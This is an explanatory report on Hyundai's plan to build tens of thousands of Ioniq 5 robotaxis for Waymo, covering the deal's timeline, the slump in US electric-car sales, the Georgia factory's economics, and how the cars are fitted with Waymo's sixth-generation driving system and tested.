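# Hyundai's plan to build tens of thousands of robotaxis for Waymo

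## What did Hyundai say it would build, and for whom?

Hyundai Motor Company, the South Korean carmaker, has agreed to supply its Ioniq 5 electric car to Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. Waymo intends to run the cars as robotaxis, which carry paying passengers with no human driver. The companies announced their partnership in October 2024 but did not give the number of cars for almost two years. On 17 September 2026, Hyundai's chief executive, José Muñoz, told an event in San Jose, California, that Hyundai would build "tens of thousands".

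Popa (2026) reported the remark in *Hyundai's answer to the EV slowdown is building tens of thousands*, for the technology site The Next Web. Muñoz said the cars would come from Hyundai's plant in Georgia. He said robotaxi manufacturing was already profitable, though deliveries for commercial service had not started, and was becoming "a business unit on itself". He also linked the work to the weak American market for electric cars, saying that rivals had written down their electric assets while Hyundai preferred to use its own.

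Popa's account is second-hand. It comes from InsideEVs, a news site about electric cars, and on the question of volume it contains exactly three of Muñoz's own words. Those three words could describe a signed order, a production plan or a hope, and they come with no number of years attached. (The odd "on itself" at least suggests that somebody took the words down as he spoke them.)

A Chinese report of the same event, 金融界's *现代汽车为Waymo造车* (2026), adds that Muñoz said other self-driving companies had expressed interest in buying from Hyundai. It does not name the companies, and expressing interest does not commit them to buy. The report appeared on Monday 21 September and places the event on the previous Thursday. *Hyundai warns the US may be next in line for a wave* (Johnson, 2026) also places Muñoz in San Jose that Thursday, talking to Reuters about Chinese competition. The date therefore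 looks reliable, though neither account of the speech names the event.

### Who makes what

Hyundai assembles the cars at Hyundai Motor Group Metaplant America (the Metaplant), its factory near Savannah, Georgia. They have backup steering and braking in case the main systems fail. The cars become robotaxis only later, when a plant in Arizona installs the self-driving equipment. Headlines tend to call them robotaxis at every stage, which makes it easy to mistake a car Hyundai has built for one already carrying paying passengers, even though fitting and testing can take months.

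Waymo started in 2009 as the Google Self-Driving Car Project, according to the company profile in AAP's *Hyundai and Waymo Enter Multi-Year, Strategic Partnership*. Its ride-hailing service is called Waymo One. The Ioniq 5 will carry the sixth generation of the Waymo Driver, the company's system of sensors, computers and software. In September 2026 Waymo had about 4,000 vehicles in 14 American cities. According to 金融界, that count includes vehicles still preparing for service.

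The Waymo Driver is a Level 4 system on the scale of driving automation that the engineering body SAE maintains. A Level 4 system does all the driving within a defined area and set of conditions, with no human needed to take over. In a passage that appears in CleanTechnica's *Hyundai Showcases AI Robotics & RoboTaxi That Could Grow EV Sales* (2026), Hyundai says the system can "perceive, make decisions, and drive independently", including in emergencies. That description is accurate but omits the limits, which matter a great deal to a robotaxi business because a Level 4 car that works in one city can't operate as a robotaxi in another until its operator has extended the system there.

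CleanTechnica was writing about Motional's Ioniq 5 robotaxi, which is separate from Waymo's. Hyundai founded Motional with the parts supplier Aptiv in 2020 and has held a majority since Aptiv cut its stake to 15% in 2024, as WardsAuto recounts. Hyundai therefore makes Ioniq 5s for two rival driverless systems, and the "tens of thousands" are for Waymo.

In 2024, the year it signed up Waymo, Hyundai set out a plan to build cars to order for self-driving companies that supply the driving system. Hyundai calls this robotaxi contract manufacturing a "foundry" business, a term from the chip industry, where a foundry makes chips to other companies' designs. The comparison is a little loose, because Waymo is buying an adapted version of the Ioniq 5, which Hyundai designed and already sells to ordinary drivers. Hyundai can therefore make the Waymo cars in an existing factory, which is a large part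 of the appeal.

### From talks to a number

News of the deal first leaked in September 2024, when InsideEVs relayed a report in the *Electronic Times*, a South Korean newspaper, that Waymo and Hyundai had met several times to discuss putting Waymo's sixth-generation system into the Ioniq 5. Waymo had been planning to use a minivan from the Chinese brand Zeekr, and the newspaper linked the talks to the 100% American tariff on Chinese-made vehicles. Waymo, Zeekr and Hyundai all declined to confirm the report to Reuters.

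The following month, Waymo (2024) announced the partnership and said the companies planned to produce Ioniq 5s with its technology "in significant volume over multiple years". Road tests were to begin by late 2025, and Waymo One riders would get the cars in the years after that. Muñoz, then Hyundai's global chief operating officer and head of its North American business, said the Metaplant team was "ready to allocate a significant number of vehicles for the Waymo fleet", a remark Electrek (2026) later quoted.

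None of these statements gives a quantity. "Allocating" cars means setting production aside for a customer, which does not oblige the customer to take them.

The testing went roughly to schedule. Levin covered its start in late 2025 in *Waymo's Hyundai Ioniq 5 Robotaxis Hit The Road For Testing*. On 8 July 2026 Waymo wrote that its "growing fleet" of Ioniq 5s had begun driving autonomously with a specialist on board, as a step towards driving with nobody at the wheel. Cars with a specialist on board are not robotaxis in the sense above, but they show that Hyundai had been supplying Ioniq 5s to Waymo well before the autumn of 2026, which complicates any later claim that deliveries have "started".

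At its investor day in Seoul on 26 August 2026, Hyundai told investors, analysts and credit rating agencies that it would begin commercial supply of Ioniq 5s from the Metaplant to Waymo in the fourth quarter of the year and expand the foundry business (Lee, 2026, *Hyundai Motor to launch more than 100 new models by 2030*). WardsAuto reported that Hyundai also aimed for the vehicles to allow robotaxi services to expand outside the United States as early as 2027.

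In August, Hyundai said when it would start but not how many robotaxis it would build. Muñoz gave a quantity three weeks later, in September in San Jose, without a finishing date.

### Have the deliveries begun?

Muñoz's later remarks do not agree with each other, at least as Korean reporters wrote them down.

On 1 October, the first day of the fourth quarter, José Muñoz was in New York for the unveiling of Hyundai's new Tucson sport utility vehicle. 최 (2026), in *호세 무뇨스 현대차 "웨이모에 로보택시 인도 시작⋯자율주행 선구자 될 것"*, quotes him as saying that Hyundai had begun delivering vehicles to Waymo "this quarter".

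On 17 November Muñoz spoke at "Silicon Valley and the World", an event held by the news organisation Semafor. 김 (2026), in *호세 무뇨스 현대차 CEO “웨이모에 아이오닉 5 내달 공급…해외 수출도”*, reported him as saying that Hyundai would supply the Ioniq 5 to Waymo in December. The December date is in the reporter's paraphrase, not in the passages quoted from Muñoz. In those, he said that there would be exports as well as American sales, that the volume would be considerable, and that this was only the beginning.

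If both reports are about the same cars, one of them is wrong. The simplest explanation is a mistake in tense. Muñoz may have said in New York something like "we start deliveries this quarter", which a reporter could easily have put in the past tense when translating it into Korean. October, November and the August plan would then all agree. This is a guess, since 최 gives only the Korean. But 최 also gives no number of cars or handover date with the remark, and later in the article repeats Hyundai's August schedule as a plan.

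Muñoz's two statements could also both be right if they refer to different batches. Waymo already had test cars, but Hyundai could have sent a few production cars to Arizona at the start of October for Waymo to fit out and check, with regular supply to follow in December. Or the first deliveries may have slipped by two months without anyone mentioning it. A slip of tense seems the most likely of the three explanations, though not by a wide margin.

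The September reports contain a similar but smaller discrepancy about when deliveries would start. Popa wrote on 21 September that the first Ioniq 5s not meant purely for testing would arrive "this quarter", which literally means by the end of that month. 金融界 reported the same day that commercial deliveries would start in the fourth quarter, after an initial test programme. The fourth quarter is the better date because it matches what Hyundai told its investors.

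Hyundai has until 31 December, the end of the fourth quarter, to meet its August target. As of 5 December 2026, no confirmation had surfaced that the December cars had reached Waymo. Nam (2026) reported in *Hyundai Motor's Motional begins commercial service of robotaxi in Las Vegas* that Motional had put its own Ioniq 5s into paid driverless service in Las Vegas that week.

### How many cars, and over how long?

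In ordinary English "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000 and fewer than 100,000. Even the bottom of that range is five times the fleet Waymo had in September, so the statement is a big one however one reads it. For the factory, though, the yearly rate matters as much as the total, and the rate depends on a period that Muñoz did not give. Some simple division shows how much room this leaves:

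| Total cars | If spread over two years | If spread over five years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20,000 | 10,000 a year | 4,000 a year |
| 50,000 | 25,000 a year | 10,000 a year |
| 90,000 | 45,000 a year | 18,000 a year |

Muñoz's comments are consistent with producing either 4,000 or 45,000 cars a year, which anyone planning a production line would treat as different businesses.

The middle row is there because the press had already put a figure on the deal. In February 2026 Electrek reported a "potential" order for 50,000 cars at an estimated price of around $50,000 each, citing Gasgoo, a Chinese car-industry news site. S&P Global's *Hyundai to supply Waymo with 50,000 Ioniq 5 autonomous vehicles by 2028* gives the same number of cars and adds a deadline and a potential value of $2.5 billion. Its title presents the supply as settled, but the text describes Hyundai as only "reportedly planning"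 it.

These look like one report repeated rather than two independent sources. The $2.5 billion figure is just 50,000 cars multiplied by $50,000, so it adds no new information. The deadline would be informative if it were reliable. If supply starts in the fourth quarter of 2026 and "by 2028" means the end of 2028, Hyundai would have nine quarters to deliver 50,000 cars, or about 22,000 a year. If it means the start of 2028, Hyundai would have only five quarters and would need to deliver 40,000 a year.

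Muñoz did not really confirm the 50,000 figure in San Jose, since his phrase would fit 25,000 just as well. 金融界 treats the September figure as the first that either company had disclosed, which implies that the February number never had official backing. That alone is not a reason to dismiss it, because the *Electronic Times* story about the talks also lacked official backing and turned out to be right within weeks. But that story came from a different outlet and made a much simpler claim, and it is easier to report correctly that two companies are talking than to get the size of an order right.

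The September figure also came from Hyundai, the seller. Waymo has spoken only of "significant volume" in October 2024 and a "growing fleet" in July 2026, without committing to anything. At the Semafor event in November, Muñoz mentioned only a considerable volume, according to 김's report. Carmakers often agree to keep a customer's order confidential, and Waymo may not want competitors to know how fast it plans to grow, so the vagueness is only weak evidence for or against the September figure.

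The contract, or even an outline of it, would settle whether "tens of thousands" is a firm order. No delivery period, agreed price or binding minimum has been made public. A binding minimum, probably the most important of these, would require Waymo to pay for an agreed number of cars, or pay a penalty, even if it needed fewer. Without one, Waymo could slow its orders whenever its expansion slowed, and Hyundai would be left with the unused capacity. In that case, the figure would be closer to Hyundai's forecast of Waymo's growth than to an order.

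## Why does Hyundai need new buyers for its electric cars?

Hyundai formally opened its electric-car factory in Georgia in March 2025. Six months later the federal government stopped subsidising electric-car purchases, and over the following year Americans bought about a quarter fewer electric cars than in 2024.

The subsidy was a tax credit of up to $7,500. It ended for cars acquired after 30 September 2025, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. New Light-Duty Vehicle Sales Tilt Toward Conventional Hybrids* (2026). The federal government also loosened its fuel-economy rules, which set targets for the average efficiency of all the cars a company sells. Selling electric cars raises that average and so lets a company sell more of its less efficient models, but this benefit is smaller when the targets are looser.

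Kothari (2026), in *Used EVs Hit A Record Share Of Overall Used Car Sales*, calls the change to the fuel-economy rules a rollback. Popa's description of them as "gone" looks too strong. The end of the credit probably explains most of the sudden drop in late 2025, because it raised the cost to buyers overnight. Fuel-economy rules work more slowly, by affecting which models carmakers build and how much they discount them.

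### Did sales slow down, or fall?

They fell. The table uses estimates from Cox Automotive, an American car-market company that owns the price guide Kelley Blue Book.

| Quarter | Electric cars sold in the US | Change on a year earlier | Share of new-car sales |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Q3 2025 | 438,487 | +29.6% | 10.5% |
| Q4 2025 | 234,000 | −36% | 5.8% |
| Q1 2026 | about 215,700 | −27.3% | about 5.8% |
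| Q2 2026 | 247,226 | −20.5% | 5.8% |
| Q3 2026 | 262,649 | −39.5% | 6.4% |

The record in the first row comes from Vehicle Remarketing's *EV Sales Hit Record in Q3 Before Incentives Expire* (2025), and the latest quarter's figure comes from Cox Automotive's *EV Sales in the U.S. Continue to Rise* (2026). The first-quarter figure is the half-year total of 462,892 from Inside Climate News' *Without Tax Credits, EV Sales Are Searching for a Spark* (2026) minus the latest quarter's sales.

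The 39.5% drop in the last row overstates the lasting loss, because it compares an ordinary summer with one in which buyers were rushing to buy before the credit ended. Comparing the second quarters of 2025 and 2026 avoids the rush and gives a fall of 20.5%. Sales in the four quarters since the credit ended total about 960,000 cars, 26% below the 1.30 million that Cox Automotive (2026) gives for 2024. Some of that fall also comes from the rush, since people who hurried to buy in September 2025 did not need another car that winter. The lasting loss is probably closer to 20% than to 40%.

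In early 2024, electric car sales were still growing, but by less than carmakers had expected. They were almost flat in 2025 and fell by about 30% in the first nine months of 2026. But they have risen for two quarters in a row since their low point at the start of 2026, and after the first of these Cox Automotive wrote that the market might be stabilising. Its forecasts deserve some caution, because at the start of the year it expected electric cars to take close to 8% of the market in 2026, and they have taken about 6% so far.

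Expensive petrol did not help the national market either. Researchers at the University of California, Davis found that the electric share of American sales did not change while petrol prices rose 47% to an average of $4.21 between April and June 2026. In California, however, the share including plug-in hybrids rose from 15.8% in the first quarter to 19.1% in the second.

Many drivers who wanted to spend less on fuel seem to have chosen hybrids, which combine a petrol engine with a small battery and mostly do not need plugging in. Hybrids made up a record 16% of new vehicle sales in the second quarter of 2026, compared with 6% for battery-electric cars, according to the U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Hybrid sales rise while battery electric sales remain lower*.

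### How far did the Ioniq 5 fall?

Sales of the Ioniq 5 have fallen with the market, though less sharply. Hyundai Motor America, the company's American sales arm, sold a record 47,039 of them in 2025, up from 44,400 in 2024. But in the last three months of 2025, after the credit ended, it sold 5,948, 58% fewer than a year before.

*The Hyundai IONIQ 5 is still in the EV sales mix* (Johnson, 2026) reports that sales for the year had passed 31,000 by 1 October 2026. That is about a quarter fewer than the 41,091 sold in the first nine months of 2025, a figure calculated by subtracting fourth-quarter sales from the 2025 total.

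But Carscoops' *Hyundai's Ioniq 5 Is Selling Better Now Than It Did* (2026) reported in July that the car was outselling its own record from when the credit was available. Both reports can be right, because a comparison made in July would leave out the summer rush of 2025, which the nine-month comparison includes. If that is the explanation, most of this year's fall is from an artificial peak, and ordinary demand for the Ioniq 5 has fallen much less than the headline numbers.

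Over the first twelve months without the credit, Hyundai sold roughly 37,000 Ioniq 5s in the United States, about 7,000 fewer than in 2024 and 10,000 fewer than in 2025. That drop is modest compared with the "tens of thousands" of cars promised for Waymo. It would not by itself explain why Hyundai wants a new kind of customer, and the size of the factory is a more important reason.

Hyundai is not short of American customers in general either. It sold 837,142 vehicles from January to November, up 2% from the same period a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Hyundai U.S. November Sales Fall 11%; Year-to-Date Sales Rise 2%* (2026), which also reports a 42% rise in hybrid sales. Total sales in November were down 11% on a year earlier, but the month had three fewer selling days (Hyundai Motor America, 2026).

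### Is the problem only American?

Electric cars took 23.2% of the European market in the first nine months of 2026, up from 17.7% a year before, according to 金融界's *美国电动车销量降30.7%，欧洲占比升至23.2%，政策与油价导致分化* (2026), which relays a Reuters report. The war in Iran had made fuel more expensive in Europe too, and Europeans responded by buying electric cars.

The Reuters analysis puts part of the difference down to policy. Strict European emissions limits push carmakers to keep launching electric models, and Chinese brands, which tariffs and a software ban largely keep out of the United States, have brought in many more. European buyers could choose from over 150 electric models in the first half of 2026, compared with about 100 in 2024, and many of them cost less than €25,000. In America the average new electric car sold for $55,842 in September, by Kothari's account. (One figure describes the cheap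 end of a market and the other an average, so the real gap is smaller than it looks.)

Price also seems to be the main obstacle in the United States. Kothari reports that Americans bought a record 47,862 used electric cars in September 2026, 21.2% more than a year earlier. If drivers had lost interest in electric cars, sales of used ones should have fallen too.

Hyundai has a different problem in South Korea, where electric cars are selling well but it is losing ground to Tesla. Hyundai sold 55,489 electric cars there in 2025, up 22%, and another 39,575 in the first half of 2026, a much faster pace. But Tesla's Korean sales nearly tripled in that half-year to 56,139, according to *Hyundai Motor's robotics momentum overshadowed by sales decline* (Lee, 2026).

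Hyundai's plans reflect this split. At the August investor day that Lee covered, the company set a target of selling 420,000 electric cars a year in Europe by 2030. For North America, it promised ten new hybrid models and said hybrids should make up half of its sales there. European demand does little for Hyundai's factory in Georgia unless the company ships cars from there to Europe.

### What did rivals write down?

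A write-down is a charge that a company takes when it decides an asset is worth less than the value on its books. For example, a carmaker might have spent $1 billion on an electric production line and since counted $200 million of that as a cost, leaving the line on its books at $800 million. If the carmaker now expects to recover only $300 million, it has to cut the value by $500 million and report that amount as a loss. No cash leaves the company when it takes the write-down, because it paid for the line years earlier.

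Ford announced the largest American charge, about $19.5 billion, in December 2025, most of it connected with its retreat from electric vehicles. General Motors announced $1.6 billion in October 2025 and a further $6 billion in January 2026. Stellantis, which owns Jeep and Chrysler, announced about €22 billion in February, although that sum also covered other problems. Besides write-downs, these totals include cash compensation for suppliers whose contracts the carmakers cancelled.

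These charges are the background to the contrast Muñoz drew in San Jose between Hyundai and its rivals. Popa quotes him describing Hyundai's approach as "make the most out of our assets". This implies that Hyundai took no comparable charge, though Muñoz did not say so outright.

It also makes a write-down sound more like a choice than it is. Accounting rules require one when a company no longer expects to recover an asset's book value. A company can avoid the charge if the asset has another profitable use, as a car factory does if it can switch to hybrids. Popa reports in the same article that Hyundai adjusted its Georgia plant to build more hybrids and fewer electric cars. Popa therefore gets the order of events wrong in writing that robotaxis are "where the electric volume went". Hybrids replaced the missing electric cars first, and commercial deliveries to Waymo had not begun in September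 2026.

The dates also cast doubt on Muñoz's own explanation. On 1 October he told 최 that Hyundai had decided to develop robotaxis because market conditions had changed. But Hyundai signed up Waymo in October 2024, a year before the credit ended. Slower growth in electric sales may have influenced that decision, but the slump that followed the end of the credit cannot have, although it has made the existing project more useful to Hyundai.

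### The factory

Hyundai put about $7.6 billion into the Metaplant, which began production in October 2024. Hyundai planned an initial capacity of 300,000 vehicles a year and has since announced an expansion to 500,000.

Doubts about making only electric cars at Hyundai's Georgia plant began before the plant built its first car. In March 2024, Muñoz said Hyundai was evaluating whether to "add some additional technologies" there and pointed to high demand for hybrids (Mollman, 2024, *Kia parent Hyundai mulls making hybrids at its EV ‘metaplant’ in Georgia*). Rivian, an American maker of electric trucks, had just paused work on a $5 billion factory in the same state.

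By the opening ceremony a year later, the new administration was rewriting the rules that favoured electric cars. Jon Ossoff, a Democratic senator from Georgia, congratulated Hyundai and warned that federal policy threatened the industry. Muñoz told reporters that "building plants on the assumption of incentives is not a good decision" (Michigan Public, 2025). Hyundai may well have followed that principle when it decided to build in Georgia, but the plant is still exposed to the effect on its customers of losing the incentive.

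On 4 September 2025, immigration agents detained about 475 people, more than 300 of them South Koreans, who were working on a battery factory that Hyundai and the Korean company LG Energy Solution were building beside the car plant. Muñoz said the raid would delay the battery factory by at least two to three months. The raid was a diplomatic embarrassment and a problem for battery supply, but it did not cause the shortage of buyers, which began four weeks later.

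In early 2026 the Metaplant was making two electric models, the Ioniq 5 and the larger Ioniq 9 (Electrek, 2026). Accounts differ on how far the move to hybrids has gone since then. Popa describes the move as complete, 金融界 describes it as Hyundai's continuing response to the market, and 최 still called the site a dedicated electric-car factory in October.

Hyundai sold 52,228 Ioniq 5s and Ioniq 9s in the United States in 2025. Even if it had built all of them at its Georgia plant, they would have used about 17% of a capacity of 300,000. This rough estimate leaves out hybrids, exports, the group's other brands and cars waiting on dealers' lots, so it doesn't measure the plant's actual utilisation. New factories also take a year or two to reach full speed, so some of the unused capacity in 2025 was normal. Still, for these two models to fill the plant, the Ioniq 5 would have had to sell several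 times its record.

### Why empty space costs money

A car factory has large fixed costs, which stay much the same however many cars it makes. They include the wearing out of buildings and machines, interest, maintenance, insurance and a good part of the payroll. It also has variable costs, such as steel, batteries and tyres, which rise with each car. If the fixed costs are *F* a year, the variable cost of one car is *v* and the factory builds *Q* cars, then

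average cost per car = *F* / *Q* + *v*

A hypothetical plant with fixed costs of $900 million a year would spend $3,000 of that per car if it built 300,000 cars, and $6,000 if it built 150,000. At 50,000 cars, the fixed cost would be $18,000 each, which is more than most carmakers could hope to recover in the price.

By the same formula, a fleet order is attractive even at a modest price. Hyundai has to pay the $900 million anyway, so it gains from any additional car that sells for more than *v*. According to 金融界, large fleet orders are also easier to predict than sales to individual drivers, provided that Waymo expands as planned.

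This reasoning holds only if the space on the production line would otherwise be empty. If Hyundai could use that space to build a hybrid, each car for Waymo would cost it the profit on that hybrid, and the robotaxi would have to earn more to be worth building. Demand for hybrids is strong enough that Hyundai may face this choice. At the August investor day, Hyundai said it would add capacity for 500,000 more vehicles a year in North America by 2030, which suggests it has other uses for its existing factory.

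The battery factory next door was designed to supply electric cars, though, and a hybrid's battery is a small fraction of the size of an Ioniq 5's. Even if Hyundai filled the whole assembly line with hybrids, the battery factory would have far too little work. An Ioniq 5 built for Waymo needs a full-sized battery, just as one for an ordinary driver does.

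## How does an Ioniq 5 become a robotaxi?

Hyundai adapts the ordinary Ioniq 5 for Waymo at a factory in Georgia, and a second factory in Mesa, Arizona, installs the Waymo Driver. Waymo then has to satisfy itself that the system can drive this car safely without a human at the wheel. As of 5 December 2026, it had not announced that it had done so.

### What Hyundai changes in Georgia

When Waymo (2024) announced the partnership, it named redundant hardware and power doors as "autonomous-ready modifications" that Hyundai would make. Popa describes the redundant hardware as a second set of steering and braking systems.

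In an ordinary car, the driver is the backup. If the electric motor that assists the steering fails, the wheel gets heavy but the driver can still turn it. If the brakes lose their power assistance, the driver can press the pedal harder. A computer can do neither, because it steers and brakes only by sending signals to motors and pumps. A second set of motors and pumps lets the car steer to the side of the road and stop if the first set fails. According to Automotive Dive, the purpose is to prevent a single-point failure, in which one broken part disables the whole car.

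The backup systems also need electricity. Neither Waymo's announcement nor Popa mentions a second power supply, though "redundant hardware" is broad enough to include one, and a little arithmetic shows why engineers would want it. Suppose that each steering system fails on a fraction *p* of trips, independently of the other, and that a shared battery fails on a fraction *c*. Then

chance of losing all steering on a trip ≈ *p*² + *c*

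If *p* is one in a million, both steering systems fail together only once in a trillion trips. But if the shared battery fails once in 10 million trips, the car loses its steering about that often, however reliable the spare motor is. A separate power supply for the backup removes most of *c*.

Powered doors let the robotaxi close a door that a passenger has left open. Without them, the car can't safely drive off and has nobody inside to shut the door, so it has to wait, possibly in a traffic lane, until a passer-by helps or Waymo sends someone. In May 2025 Waymo was giving over 250,000 paid rides a week. If one in 1,000 had ended with a door left open, cars would have been stranded more than 250 times a week.

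### Which work happens where?

Reports seem to disagree about how complete the cars are when they leave Georgia. TechRadar's *Robotaxis are ramping up*, from October 2024, predicted that they would "effectively roll off the production line ready to go", needing no further changes to hardware or software. 金融界 reported in September 2026 that the cars would arrive with the modifications Waymo's sixth-generation system requires. Popa wrote on the same day that a plant in Arizona installs the system.

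The two 2026 reports are compatible, because a car can be ready to receive the Waymo Driver without having one. Waymo (2026) uses "ready" in this sense in a February post about the sixth generation, which says it works with carmakers to make their base vehicles "Waymo Driver ready". Its 2024 announcement also said the Driver would be installed after the cars were assembled in Georgia. TechRadar's version is wrong, or at least leaves out a factory.

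| Stage | Place | Work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Assembly | Metaplant, Georgia | Hyundai builds the car with backup steering and braking and powered doors |
| Fitting | Mesa, Arizona | Waymo and its manufacturing partner Magna install the sensors and computers |
| Final checks | Mesa, Arizona | Waymo tests the installed system and prepares the car for service |
| Entry into service | Phoenix, or a depot in another city | Waymo adds the car to its fleet |

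Hyundai does the work that would be hardest to do once the car is built. Adding a second braking system to a finished car means taking some of it apart, and 金融界 notes that preparing cars on the production line makes deployment simpler than extensively converting them afterwards.

The drawback of using two factories is that each car must travel roughly 2,000 miles between them. A car for Waymo's Atlanta service would travel about 4,000 miles, to Arizona and back, even though Hyundai builds it about 250 miles from Atlanta.

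Waymo (2026) announced a different arrangement with Toyota in October. Toyota is to build the electric bZ4X and install Waymo's hardware in it "under one roof" at a plant in Japan. Hyundai could presumably do the same in Georgia, but Waymo would then need a second American installation line while the one in Mesa still had room to grow.

### The sixth-generation Waymo Driver

Waymo unveiled the sixth generation of its self-driving system in August 2024, with 13 cameras, four lidars, six radars and external microphones (Waymo, 2024). Together they cover the car's surroundings out to 500 metres, day and night. A car travelling at 65 miles an hour takes about 17 seconds to cover that distance, which is ample time to stop for an object in the road.

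Each kind of sensor makes up for weaknesses in the others. Cameras pick up colour and writing, so the system depends on them for traffic lights and signs, but they do badly in glare and darkness. Lidar measures distance by timing the reflections of laser pulses it sends out, and uses those measurements to build a three-dimensional picture of the scene. Radar does something similar with radio waves, which get through rain and snow better than light, and also measures how fast an object is approaching or receding.

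The timing in a lidar has to be extremely fine. If a pulse returns after a time *t*, and *c* now stands for the speed of light, the object's distance is

*d* = *c* × *t* / 2

where the division by two accounts for the trip out and back. A reflection from 500 metres away returns after about 3.3 millionths of a second. Waymo says its short-range lidars provide the centimetre-scale accuracy that a car needs near pedestrians and opening car doors. One centimetre corresponds to a difference of less than a tenth of a billionth of a second.

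The microphones pick up the sound of sirens and railway crossings. Waymo arranges them around the roof dome to reduce wind noise and to help the system work out where a siren is coming from, often before the cameras can see the emergency vehicle.

To work out exactly where it is, the car has to compare its sensor readings with detailed maps that Waymo has made in advance, as Automotive Dive explains. This is one reason Waymo has to extend its service city by city.

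The biggest visible change from the fifth generation is the number of cameras. Waymo says the new system has 13, down from 29 according to newmobility.news' *Waymo scales up its driverless cars with cheaper hardware* (2026). That is a 55% reduction, although the article gives 42%, which doesn't fit its own numbers. InsideEVs' *Waymo’s Wild-Looking Chinese Van Is Ready For Prime Time* gives the new system 16 cameras, which conflicts with Waymo's count and with its statement that the new system has less than half as many cameras as the old one. InsideEVs may have confused the number of cameras remaining with the number removed, which is 16.

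Waymo can use fewer cameras because each one captures more detail. The new image sensor has 17 megapixels, compared with 5 or 8 for the alternatives Waymo cites. If all 13 cameras have the new sensor, they produce about as many pixels as 28 cameras of 8 megapixels. Waymo has also moved more of the image processing onto chips it designed, which replace several separate components.

Waymo also reworked the lidar to cope better with heavy road spray and distortion from highly reflective signs, and wrote new radar software for rain and snow. It has fitted cleaning systems to keep the sensors clear, and can adapt them for colder cities. Lidar and radar parts have become cheaper across the industry as carmakers put them in ordinary cars. According to newmobility.news, Waymo puts the cost at under $20,000 per vehicle, but in its own February post Waymo says only that costs have fallen. The claims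 of better performance also come from Waymo, which has an obvious interest in saying that its cheaper system performs better.

Waymo's Ioniq 5 has 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars, for a total of 23 sensors, not counting the microphones. Motional's version of the car has more than 30 sensors.

### Fitting and calibration

The placement of the sensors depends on the shape of the car. Waymo's fifth-generation lidars, cameras and radars needed different fields of view, so the company had to position them carefully to keep them from blocking one another (Waymo, 2020). Waymo has rearranged its sixth-generation sensors to fit the Ioniq 5 and has to adapt the software to match.

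After fitting the sensors, the plant has to calibrate them by measuring exactly where each one points. The effect of a small error grows with distance. If a camera points one degree away from where the software assumes, the software will misplace an object 100 metres ahead by 1.7 metres, about half the width of a traffic lane. At 500 metres the error is nearly 9 metres, enough to put a stopped lorry in the wrong lane.

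Waymo then checks the whole system and prepares the car for service. According to Waymo's *Scaling our fleet through U.S. manufacturing* (2025), a car assigned to Phoenix could drive itself out of the factory and pick up its first public passenger less than 30 minutes later. Cars for other cities could start service within hours of reaching their local depot.

Those times were for Jaguar I-Paces with the fifth-generation system, which had already carried passengers for years. Waymo only had to show that each new Jaguar worked as well as the thousand or more before it. The first Ioniq 5s have no predecessors, so Waymo has to validate the model before it can release individual cars that fast.

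### Why start with an ordinary electric car?

A robotaxi earns money only while it is on the road, so range and charging speed matter more to Waymo than to most private owners. Waymo expects the Ioniq 5 to work long shifts on a single charge. Besides the motor, the battery has to power the sensors and computers, even when the car is standing still. Quartz (2026) reported that in July 2026 a group of Waymo's cars in San Francisco sat in gridlock so long that their batteries ran out.

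The Ioniq 5 charges quickly because its electrical system works at 800 volts, about twice the voltage of many electric cars. Power is voltage multiplied by current, so at double the voltage a charger can deliver the same power with half the current. The heat in a cable rises with the square of the current, so halving the current cuts the heat to a quarter, which leaves room to charge faster. If 10,000 cars each spent half an hour less a day charging, Waymo would gain 5,000 hours of availability a day, as much as about 200 extra cars working around the clock.

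Certification is simpler too. In the United States, carmakers themselves certify that their models meet federal safety standards, and Hyundai has already done this for the Ioniq 5. Hyundai and Waymo still need to make sure the modified car meets those standards, but they don't have to start with an untested body or request an exemption for a vehicle without a steering wheel.

For repairs, there is already a supply of windscreens, bumpers and suspension parts, along with mechanics who know the car, because Hyundai has sold more than 120,000 Ioniq 5s in the United States since the start of 2024. Waymo has already had to depend on a model that was going away. It received its last Jaguar in early 2025 and had to plan on fitting out its remaining stock through 2026.

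The Ioniq 5 lacks a cabin designed for passengers alone. The driver's seat, steering wheel and pedals take up the front corner of the car and are useless once nobody drives. Its doors swing outwards, so they need space at the kerb and get in the way of cyclists when open. Waymo's purpose-built robotaxi, the Ojai, has a boxier body that is reportedly easier for disabled passengers to use, according to Engadget's *Waymo’s sixth-generation autonomous fleet has fewer sensors ‘without compromising safety’*.

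These are probably minor drawbacks for most trips, though a passenger who uses a wheelchair might reasonably disagree. Waymo points to the Ioniq 5's legroom, headroom and luggage space, and the Jaguars it built its business with also have a driver's seat. Counting Toyota's bZ4X, Waymo has now picked an ordinary electric car three times.

### Testing so far

Waymo tests new hardware on closed courses, in simulation and on public roads. The Ioniq 5 benefits from Waymo's work on other vehicles, since the software learns from driving across the whole fleet, including cars with older hardware. But the Ioniq 5 brakes, turns and accelerates differently from the Ojai, and its sensors sit in different places, so Waymo can't carry over all of its results from the Ojai.

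In July, Waymo's *From the road* (2026) announced the switch to autonomous driving with a specialist on board, who can take over if the system makes a mistake. The switch came about eight months after road testing began. If the cars began driving themselves only then, people presumably drove them in the earlier tests, perhaps to collect sensor data, though Waymo did not say so.

Several steps remain. Waymo said in June 2026 that it carries out a formal safety review before deployment on public roads. When it began driverless operations with the Ojai in February 2026, it gave rides to employees and their guests first. Washenko (2026) reported in *Waymo Ojai vans are now available for all riders in three cities* that the vans became available to all riders in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles in August.

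The Ojai therefore took about six months to go from its first driverless trips to general service. If the Ioniq 5 began driverless trips in January 2027 and took as long, the public could ride in it from about July. It might well take less time, because it is the second vehicle with the sixth-generation system, after the Ojai. A problem in validation could also make it take longer. Outsiders can't tell which is more likely, because Waymo has published too little about the Ioniq 5 tests, such as the miles driven or how often specialists intervened.

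Hyundai plans to begin commercial supply in the last quarter of 2026, so on this timetable the first production cars could reach Arizona months before Waymo is ready to put passengers in them. The gap need not be a problem, because Waymo could use some of the cars to enlarge its test fleet and have the rest fitted out in advance. But a delivery in December would give little indication of when the cars will start carrying paying passengers.

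### How many cars can Arizona fit out?

The Mesa plant covers 239,000 square feet, about four American football fields. In May 2025 Waymo said the plant would produce "tens of thousands" of vehicles a year at full capacity, the same vague phrase Muñoz later used for the Hyundai cars. Full capacity was still some way off, because Waymo planned to introduce an automated assembly line "over time". In February 2026 Waymo wrote that it was only beginning to scale up towards tens of thousands a year.

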